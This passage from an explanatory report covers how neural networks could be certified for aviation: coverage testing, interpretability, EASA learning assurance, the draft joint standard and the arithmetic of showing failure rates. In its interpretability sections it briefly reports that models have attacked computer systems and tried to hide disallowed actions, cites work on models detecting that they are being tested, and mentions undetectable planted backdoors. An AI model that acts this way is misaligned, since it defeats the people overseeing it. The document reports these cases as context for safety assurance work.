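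A reviewer could work out by reasoning what the two-unit network does in every case. With a large network, the only general way to learn the output for a new image is to run the network on it, and there are too many possible images to test them all. Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10^24,000. Mathematical proofs can sometimes replace this testing, mainly for small networks.

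### Coverage measures for neurons

Testers might count neurons instead of lines of code. DeepXplore, a testing system introduced in 2017, measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated significantly. On the two-unit network, this measure works better than code coverage. A test with heights of 7 and 4 activates only unit 1, so coverage is 50%, and the tester knows to try a case where the second aircraft is higher. Neuron coverage would also expose the fault described above, because a unit 2 that ignores y never activates for any height above zero.

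Full neuron coverage still doesn't show that the weights are right. Suppose unit 2's weights are −0.65 and 0.8 when they should be −1 and 1. With heights of 7 and 4, unit 2 outputs zero and the network gives 3. With heights of 4 and 7, unit 2 outputs 3, since −0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 3, and the network again gives 3. Both answers are correct, and the two tests cover both units. But with heights of 20 and 21 the network gives 3.8, so it reports 3,800 feet between aircraft that are only 1,000 feet apart. The problem is worse in a large network, because each neuron may respond to many kinds of input, and a wrong answer may occur only when an unusual combination of neurons is active together, which the tests have activated only separately.

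Researchers responded with stricter measures. Some measures divide the range of each neuron's output into bands and count how many the tests reach, and others look for outputs outside the range seen in training. Another adapts modified condition/decision coverage by replacing conditions with neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents a tool for comparing six such measures and reports that the most effective one may depend on the model and the task. This is a problem for a standard, which needs one measure that developers can apply to every project.

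Experiments around 2020 cast doubt on whether neuron coverage worked at all, because tests with higher coverage did not reliably expose more faults. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes the value of neuron coverage as debated, and adds that people have long disputed the value of ordinary structural coverage as well. But when tests leave a line of conventional code uncovered, a reviewer can ask what that line is for, whereas an uncovered neuron leads only to a row of weights.

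Later work has focused mostly on the network's inputs rather than its structure. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* proposes building a compact model of the inputs that the training data describe, and measuring how much of it the tests cover. Cofer suggests that testers of a simple network could cover its whole operational design domain at high resolution. For the two-unit network, testing 100 values of each height in every combination would take 10,000 tests, which is easy. A camera has too many pixels for that, so he asks whether testers could instead count scenarios, which are combinations of conditions such as weather, lighting and runway position. These measures belong with the checks on data and training that developers of learned models now use in place of code review.

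### Reading networks with interpretability

Some interpretability researchers dispute that large networks are unreadable. They try to explain in human terms what happens inside a network, and the most ambitious have hoped to explain all of it. If they succeeded, a reviewer could review that explanation.

The simplest method is to study one neuron at a time. Researchers run many texts or images through the network and look for what the inputs that strongly activate a neuron have in common. They then test their description by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. But the inputs that activate a neuron often seem to have nothing in common. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

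Many researchers blamed superposition, and from 2023 they tried to undo it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the neurons' activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's account, gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 "chair".

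Early results were exciting, but by 2024 and 2025 researchers had found problems with the method. According to the same account, different teams extracted different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. Autoencoders can also score well on some common measures when researchers train them on a network with random weights, so a good score is weak evidence that the features reflect what a network has learned.

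To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how features or neurons affect one another. A group of them that works together is called a circuit. Researchers trace a circuit by calculating, for a particular input, how much each feature or neuron contributed to later ones and to the output. They draw the result as an attribution graph. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that such a graph describes why a model behaves as it does on a specific example. They regard interference between features that share weights as a central obstacle to explaining the model more broadly. An attribution graph is therefore like the record of a single test run, whereas a code reviewer wants to know what the program will do on every input.

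*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, described problems the field had yet to solve. At the end of that year, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team he leads at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models to understand them completely. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on practical tasks. As one example, he cited a study of whether a Claude model could detect that researchers were testing it, in which a simple adjustment of the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

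### The case for readable neurons

The outlook improved in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who had helped popularise the idea of superposition, argued in an essay that he and others had misread the evidence for it.

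Cammarata wrote that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects V shapes, which appear in both. In language models, he found neurons that had started with one meaning and acquired related ones. One that responded to the letters "iy" later responded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's main figures, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only about 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

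Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar change for GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, and he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have a single main meaning. Mowshowitz cautions that the older and newer figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. A more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), followed in November. It tested descriptions of neurons in several ways, including by using them to predict when the neurons would fire, and concluded that neurons are sparse, predictable, and possible to describe concisely.

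Researchers have made real progress in understanding individual neurons. The people who called this hopeless were probably wrong, and there is a good chance that researchers will soon have descriptions of nearly every neuron in some large models. They can already do better with very small networks. In one toy network that uses shared neurons to compute several functions, researchers worked out how it shared them, then built networks by hand on the same scheme that performed about as well as the trained one. That is close to what a reviewer would want, because a description that lets someone rebuild the network can't have left out much that matters.

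### What a reviewer would still need

The figures for large models count neurons, and it isn't clear how much of a model's behaviour the descriptions explain. If reviewers couldn't explain 2 to 4% of a 250,000-line program, they would have 5,000 to 10,000 unexplained lines. Under DO-178C, even one line without a requirement is something to investigate.

The explained neurons might also cause trouble. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The summary "Colorado" would be right almost every time, which is good enough for most research, but in a safety-critical system the rare mode may be the one that kills someone. Nanda objects that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, and that neurons that look harmless may have a harmful effect in combination. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks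 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he told critics and admirers of Cammarata's essay that it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely.

Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a reviewer would not know what each one is supposed to do. Suppose researchers found that the runway network relied on a neuron that responds to pointed shapes. A reviewer could then ask whether pointed shapes are a sensible guide to the centreline, which would be much more useful than reading a list of numbers. But the team would be writing the requirement to match what the network already did. The FAA had the same concern about companies that wrote requirements for existing code.

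Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's case for the change is largely about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what a model writes. These reasons don't imply that a full account is impossible. But the work Lindsey describes is more like accident investigation and monitoring than the review of a finished design,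 and it can be very useful without being complete.

Interpretability therefore doesn't yet meet a code reviewer's standard for large networks. It can find particular faults, such as the reliance on noodles, and a certification authority would be right to take them seriously, but it can't yet support the claim that no others remain. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who means to deceive the reviewer can plant certain defects in a learned model that even someone with full access to its weights can't feasibly find. A company that buys a trained network therefore has good reason to ask who trained it and on what data.

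## Checking the data and the training process instead of the code

If nobody can read a network's design, assessors can examine its training data, how the developers trained it, and how it performs on held-out examples. EASA calls this learning assurance. Its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, applies development assurance to the learning process. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in that process. The finished model must also perform as required on new inputs (generalisation) and handle noise and unusual conditions (robustness).

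A code reviewer examines the program that will run on the aircraft, whereas under learning assurance people mostly examine evidence such as photographs, labels, training logs and test scores, and infer from it that the weights are good enough.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements, design and code down the left side and the matching tests up the right. In a project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning avionics, extended the V into a W. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), developers specify the learned part, gather data, train a model and verify it in the first half of the W. In the second half, they put that model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

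| Step | What an assessor inspects |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned part | Measurable thresholds, and links to the system's requirements |
| Operational design domain | A list of operating conditions with their ranges |
| Data collection and labelling | Data requirements, the origin of each item, labelling instructions, results of label checks |
| Division of the data | Lists of what is in the training, validation and test sets, and the rule for dividing them |
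| Training | A plan written beforehand, and a log of the data, code and settings behind each model |
| Verification of the trained model | Test scores for each operating condition, and an analysis of the failures |
| Conversion to the onboard computer | An exact description of the model, the code and weight file made from it, and the compiler settings |
| Verification on the onboard computer | A comparison with the trained model's outputs, running time and memory use |

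Cima and colleagues' main example is a camera system that looks for other aircraft. A simplified version, with invented figures, can show which errors each step catches. Suppose a light aircraft has a forward-facing camera, and a network marks any other aircraft in each picture so that a display can warn the pilot. The engineers want 30 seconds' warning, so if the two aircraft are closing at 100 metres per second, the network has to find the other aircraft from 3 kilometres away.

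### Requirements and the operational design domain

Nobody can completely specify the task of spotting another aircraft in a picture, so engineers state how often the network must be right. They might require it to find the aircraft in at least 95% of pictures taken within 3 kilometres of it.

An assessor should question that requirement. The camera takes many pictures a second, so it hardly matters if the network misses one picture in 20 at random. But a network that misses every picture of one aircraft in 20 could also score 95%, and it would give no warning in those encounters. The requirement should count encounters as well as pictures. Someone has to notice this problem at the first step, because every later step measures the network against the requirement as written.

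*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives a real set of requirements. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so the team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, trained a network to estimate weight during take-off. The network's input is 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, each sampled 25 times over about 12 seconds. Its average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. The team also limited how much the estimate may change when the inputs change by the smallest step the computer can represent. For every permitted input, each calculation inside the network must stay within its stated range.

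The weight estimator's operational design domain is a range for each measurement, so ordinary software can check the readings and mark the estimate as invalid if any reading is out of range. Developers may also narrow the domain to exclude conditions where they have little data or the model does badly. A camera's domain is harder to define because it covers conditions in the outside world, such as daylight, haze, the height of the sun and the ground behind the other aircraft. A program can't easily tell from a picture whether all of these are within limits.

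If nobody lists hot-air balloons among the things the camera must detect, the developers will collect no pictures of balloons, the test set will contain none, and every later measurement will give a good result.

### Collecting, labelling and dividing the data

Developers next decide how many pictures they need for each combination of conditions. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025), Trung Pham of the FAA distinguishes two faults to look for. The data may leave part of the operational design domain empty, or may sample one part so heavily that it shifts the model. The camera's developers would discover from a simple count that they had hardly any pictures taken over snow, but they couldn't use it to find a gap in a condition that nobody thought to count.

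Labels are another source of error. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view across 4,000 pixels, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 13 pixels wide at 3 kilometres, and its fuselage seen from the front covers only a couple. People who draw boxes around aircraft will overlook some of these, and the network will learn to overlook similar ones. If the same people labelled the test pictures, its misses will count as correct answers. A second person checking the labels will catch careless mistakes, but not an aircraft too faint for either person to see. The developers could catch such aircraft by recording their positions by satellite navigation and working out where they must be in the picture.

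The developers then divide the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set for measuring the chosen model. Cima and colleagues stress that the test set should play no part in training or choosing the model, and that developers who do evaluate several models on it need careful controls. If they tried 20 models on the test set and kept the best, they might have kept the one that happened to suit those pictures.

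Developers can easily make mistakes when dividing video into training and test sets. Suppose they have a million pictures from 200 flights, and a program shuffles them and sets 15% aside for testing. Nearly every test picture will have a near-copy in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, so the network can score well by memorizing the training pictures. The developers should divide the data by flight instead, with perhaps 140 flights for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing. An assessor could spot this mistake in the file lists within minutes, but would struggle to find it by studying the finished network.

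Dividing the data by flight can still leave some problems undetected. If the developers used the same white Cessna as the other aircraft on all 200 flights, the network may have learned to find white Cessnas rather than aircraft in general, and testing on those flights will not reveal this.

### Training and testing the model

Before training starts, the developers write down which measures they will use, which kinds of network they will try, how they will choose among them, and what computers and software they will train on. During training they keep a log so that an engineer can trace the delivered model back to the raw data. These records work like configuration management for ordinary code. An engineer could use them to discover that a model was trained on an old, faulty set of labels, but they contain little about what the model has learned. A team can follow its plan exactly and still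 produce a network that detects white Cessnas but no other aircraft.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers not to rely on the training software. Developers who claim that the training process itself reliably produces a safe model must qualify the software and computers used for training. Others can treat training much as avionics engineers treat an unqualified compiler, and verify the output.

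They do this mainly by running the model on the test set. Averages can mislead here too. Suppose the sun is low in 10% of the test pictures, and that the network finds 60% of the aircraft in those and 99% in the rest. Its overall score is

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 99% = 95.1%,

which meets the requirement, although the network misses two aircraft in five when the sun is low. Once an assessor has the scores for each condition, the developers can collect more pictures, exclude low sun from the operational design domain, or add another sensor. The failures also feed into the safety assessment of the whole system.

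EASA expects developers to quantify how far performance may fall on new inputs, which takes statistical arguments as well as a test score. It also wants engineers to be able to explain the model's outputs to some extent. For a model that processes camera images, they might use heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. If the heatmaps kept highlighting white paint, engineers might consider the Cessna as the reason.

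The W also includes an independent check of the data and the learning, to confirm that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements for completeness and representativeness. EASA has funded research on tools for assessing both properties, through the MLEAP project, because representativeness is difficult to measure.

### Moving the model to the aircraft's computer

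So far, engineers have tested only the trained model. The installed model is a different program on a different processor. Engineers may have rewritten it in another language, stored its weights with fewer digits or changed the order of its calculations. They must either repeat all the tests on the aircraft's computer or show that the two models compute the same, or nearly the same, results.

Rounding alone can make them differ. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. Normally it multiplies first, rounds 1.3653 to 1.37, and subtracts to get 0.01. Some processors have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end and gives 0.0053. Real processors keep many more digits, so the differences are usually tiny, but a network does a very large number of these calculations.

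Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out a way to decide how much difference is acceptable. By semantics preservation they mean that the installed model stays within every limit that the trained model met in testing. If f(x) is the correct answer for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the installed model's, then

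|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − f(x)| + |f₂(x) − f₁(x)|.

The installed model's error can't exceed the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models. For one version of the weight estimator, the trained model's average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the installed model must also meet the limit if the two never differ by more than 0.017. The team calculated this margin for each of its measures and applied the strictest, 0.008.

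They then compared outputs on 4,288 examples. On an avionics processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007, far inside the margin. They also tried more compact number formats on an Intel server. A standard 16-bit format passed with a largest difference of 0.003. Another 16-bit format, which uses fewer bits for precision, failed with 0.02, and 12-bit integers also failed.

This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the camera's engineers could run both versions of their network on millions of unlabelled pictures. That takes much less work than extending the test set. The pictures are still only a sample, though, and a larger difference might occur on one the engineers didn't try. The team suggests that future work might prove the bound.

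Part of the difficulty is describing a network exactly enough for someone else to rebuild it. The team distinguishes four levels of detail:

- the mathematics alone
- the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it
- the order of every addition and multiplication
- how the processor carries out each operation, including any fused instructions

ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging neural networks, does not meet the second level. An ONNX file may look like a complete specification but still require the implementer to guess some details.

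For the 2026 weight estimator, Valot and colleagues applied a stricter criterion, requiring the installed model's outputs to match the trained model's to the last bit. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format, and eight matched on every test example. The ninth, which used fused multiply-add, did not. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed this fault, which disappeared when they switched the same compiler to strict arithmetic.

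The team also replaced smooth curves in the network, which were slow to calculate on the onboard computer, with simple upper and lower limits. They warned that the network might then need more training to recover its accuracy. Developers may therefore have to return to the first half of the W after making a change during conversion.

The weights were kept in a separate data file, which the aircraft's computer checks for corruption at startup. Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected this arrangement for large networks as impossible to verify. In the W-shaped process, tests of the trained model are meant to supply the missing evidence. Developers can put new weights in the file without changing the code, but they must verify the retrained model first.

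An exact copy reproduces the original's mistakes, so if the trained network misses aircraft over snow, the installed copy will too. Comparing the two models can also miss faults in the equipment around them. Suppose the aircraft's camera sends its colours in the order blue, green, red, and the network expects red, green, blue. If the engineers feed both models the same prepared pictures, the outputs will match. They will find the fault only when they test the installed network with the real camera. They also need to check in that test that its warnings arrive in time to be useful.

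### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA's most detailed finished text on learning assurance is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, a 283-page guidance document published in March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them as a team. These levels describe how people and the system share the work and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A camera system that only warns the pilot would be Level 1. If it could also steer the aircraft away while the pilot supervised, it would be Level 2.

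EASA calls the paper's objectives usable but does not present them as definitive guidance. Its staff can apply them to a particular product through that project's certification documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only models trained on labelled examples, and none in components at assurance levels A or B. Developers also can't claim a lower assurance level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

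EASA then proposed formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and is meant to allow AI to spread later to further areas of aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation. The second proposal does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

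EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue also explores Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. Comments were due by 12 August, and the text is still a proposal.

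### The joint standard and its limits

Aircraft makers would prefer one standard that both European and American authorities accept, as they have for ordinary software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft follows the W-shaped process and introduces the "machine learning constituent", which groups one or more models with the software that prepares their inputs and outputs. Developers assure the group as a unit, so the step that puts the camera's colours in order is checked along with the network.

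According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the standard's first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, up to Level C, and leaves out information security and human factors. The camera's developers could not use the standard for the network if the hazard assessment found that missing an aircraft could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

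The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and no announcement of its publication had appeared by early December. Developers such as Valot's team have therefore been working to a draft, and EASA has worried that the standard might come too late to support the agency's own rules. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

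### The FAA's objection

The FAA has started from individual projects instead of general rules. Its August 2024 roadmap, summarised in FAA (2024), calls for using existing regulation as much as possible and distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency plans to begin with less critical functions and base broader guidance on experience.

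Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on how developers build a model, as opposed to how the finished model performs. Pham makes the underlying argument in his slides. The aircraft's engineers set a component's requirements without regard to how anyone will build it, so the checks against those requirements shouldn't depend on how it was built either. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and then supply evidence:

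| Characteristic | Meaning | Question about the camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | How closely do its boxes match the labelled aircraft? |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What does it do in fog, if fog is excluded? |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model is in use | How often will it miss an aircraft? |
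| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | How sure can the engineers be of that figure? |
| Sensitivity | Change in output after a small change in input | Does a little noise make an aircraft vanish? |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Do the pictures include every background and sun height? |

SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation doesn't mention the objection, but it contains a reply. The draft relies on system-level requirements for performance and data quality, and treats safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds. Developers must still do a hazard assessment. The draft is restricted to frozen models and Level C to limit the risk from a new technology.

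The FAA is right that good records can accompany a bad network, but measurements of the finished model also depend on the training process. If near-copies of the test pictures got into the training set, the camera's expected error will look very low, and an assessor who has only the network and its score can't detect the overlap. The FAA's own six characteristics include data completeness, which is a property of the data.

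Both sides want measured performance and well-documented data, so they are closer than the dispute suggests. They differ more on how much credit to give a good process beyond what the measurements show. This may not matter much at Levels C and D, because developers can test much of what they need to. It would matter far more at Level A, where no test set comes close to demonstrating the required failure rate.

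## How much testing it takes to show a failure rate

An assessor can also test a network as a black box, supplying inputs and checking the outputs without considering how developers made the network or looking inside it. This works the same way for a learned model as for hand-written code, so decades of research on software reliability apply to both.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

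P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−rt).

If testers see no failure, either the rate is low or they were lucky. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, they must test for so long that a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through. Setting e^(−rt) to 0.05 gives t = ln 20 ÷ r. Since ln 20 is about 3,

t ≈ 3/r.

| Rate to show, per hour | Assurance level with that limit | Hours without failure | Time for one system running nonstop |
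|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the testers need about 4.7/r hours for the same confidence. If the developers retrain the model to correct the fault, they have a new model, so strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again.

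For learned models, both EASA and the draft joint standard stop at Level C for now, which is roughly the highest level whose required failure rate can be shown by testing. A hundred test aircraft flying nonstop could log 300,000 hours in four months, which is expensive but imaginable, whereas three billion hours would take them 3,400 years. Regulators have not turned this arithmetic into a rule. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists the kinds of evidence a developer should supply but does not specify how much is enough at each level.

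### The limits described in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot show very low failure rates. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Testers running ten copies around the clock would wait on average about 114,000 years for the first failure.

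Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

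The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same is probably true of networks, since two companies' camera systems may both miss an aircraft against a low sun.

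Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to show a failure rate in the one-in-a-billion range. Cheap computing has since made long simulated tests easier. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. For a camera system, the simulator must also produce realistic pictures.

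The 1993 paper also put the problem in Bayesian terms, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no opinion at all, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds that it will last a billion more must first observe a billion hours without failure. Evidence about the development process helps less than people might expect. If a method has produced ten excellent programs in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will be excellent, which is well short of near-certainty.

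Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They had not proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although people have cited them for one. They also disliked seeing their argument used to defend certification without a failure figure. They wanted authorities to admit how limited their confidence was, and then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

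### Prior evidence and fleet data

Most assessors have an opinion before testing starts, because they have seen the design reviews and the record of similar systems. But they could choose a starting belief that guarantees the answer they want. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable starting belief consistent with it.

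For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults and know nothing about how often it would fail if it had some. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would have survived the t₀ hours of testing. The chance of a failure in the next t₀ hours is then

0.1x(1 − x) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x).

The worst value of x is about 0.49, which gives 2.6%. The assessor with no opinion would have put the chance at 50%.

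This supports putting a system into service gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a scheme for self-driving cars, in which a small fleet limits the early risk and its safe operation justifies a larger one. Fleets gather hours quickly. A thousand airliners each flying 3,300 hours a year would reach 300,000 hours in about five weeks, but would need about 900 years to reach three billion.

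The method suits hand-written code better than networks, because the assessor needs grounds for the initial 90% confidence that the system has no faults. An assessor couldn't reasonably have that confidence in a camera network that misses one picture in 20. The assessor could instead be 90% sure that the network's failure rate is below some target, but under the conservative method no amount of failure-free running would then justify claiming a rate lower than the target.

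Fleet records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad consider software in a car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. In their invented example, the software makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them missed hazards and two needless interventions. If the log records only four failures, the assessor has to guess which kind each one was, and Salako and Muhammad show that even guesses meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Classifying the errors is also difficult, because when the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and analysts must reconstruct it.

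### From images to flight hours

Developers measure a network's errors per image, while aviation limits failures per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the conversion for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

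Pilots also look for the signs, so a missing warning counts as Minor, which limits it to one per 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment sets the network's share of that limit at 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the chance of missing each sign must be below 2 in 10,000.

The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

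P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing a sign. With two signs on a four-hour flight, that is one missed sign in 40,000 flight hours, from a network that misses one image in ten.

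But misses tend to occur together, as with the camera that looks for other aircraft, because successive images show the same sign in the same light. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none. With the same miss rate of one image in ten, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is good enough for setting the requirements, provided that testers verify those requirements on real sequences. By the 3/r rule, testers would need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to show a rate below 2 in 10,000.

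Without voting over several images or an independent monitor, any wrong output from the network could be a system failure. At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's target for a 10-hour flight would then allow about three errors in a million billion inputs. With either safeguard, the network could have a much higher error rate and still meet the target.

### How many test images are enough

Testers can measure a network's error rate on their test images, but they want to know its error rate on all the images it will meet in service. A generalisation bound limits the likely gap between the two. Pai uses a standard one, Hoeffding's inequality:

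P(gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of test images and ε is the largest gap the testers will tolerate. For the sign network, Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger gap. Then

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²),

which comes to 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple the number.

This calculation works only for images not used in training. Training selects weights that suit the training images, so a bound based on those images has to allow for every set of weights that training might have selected. For a small network with 13,000 weights of 16 bits each, the simplest bound of this kind raises the requirement from 26,393 images to about 500 million. Researchers have found tighter bounds, and a consortium led by Airbus Protect tried several of them for EASA. EASA's *MLEAP*, the 2024 summary of that two-year project,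 reports that these bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the test images are independent. At ten images a second, 26,393 images amount to 44 minutes of video, which someone could film at one airport on one sunny morning. The formula would produce the same result for that video as for 26,393 independent images, although the video might show only a few dozen signs. The number of separate approaches, at different airports and in different weather, is a better measure of how much the testers have learned.

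The test images must also resemble those the network will process in service. If it rains on a tenth of flights but on none of the test days, the bound does not cover the rainy flights, however large n is.

### What MLEAP found about data and robustness

The MLEAP consortium tried its methods for checking data on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. It identified more than 15 factors that affect how complete and representative a dataset is, but no tool it tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods gave useful hints about tables and images only when experts interpreted the results, and the tests on speech data produced nothing helpful.

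Better tools may not make it possible to measure a dataset's completeness objectively, because an assessor would have to know everything that can happen in service and how often. Developers also have reason to make their training data less representative, because a network needs many examples of a rare case to learn it. If they also add pictures of rare cases, such as those with a low sun, to the test set, the average error on that set no longer estimates the error in service unless they reweight the results.

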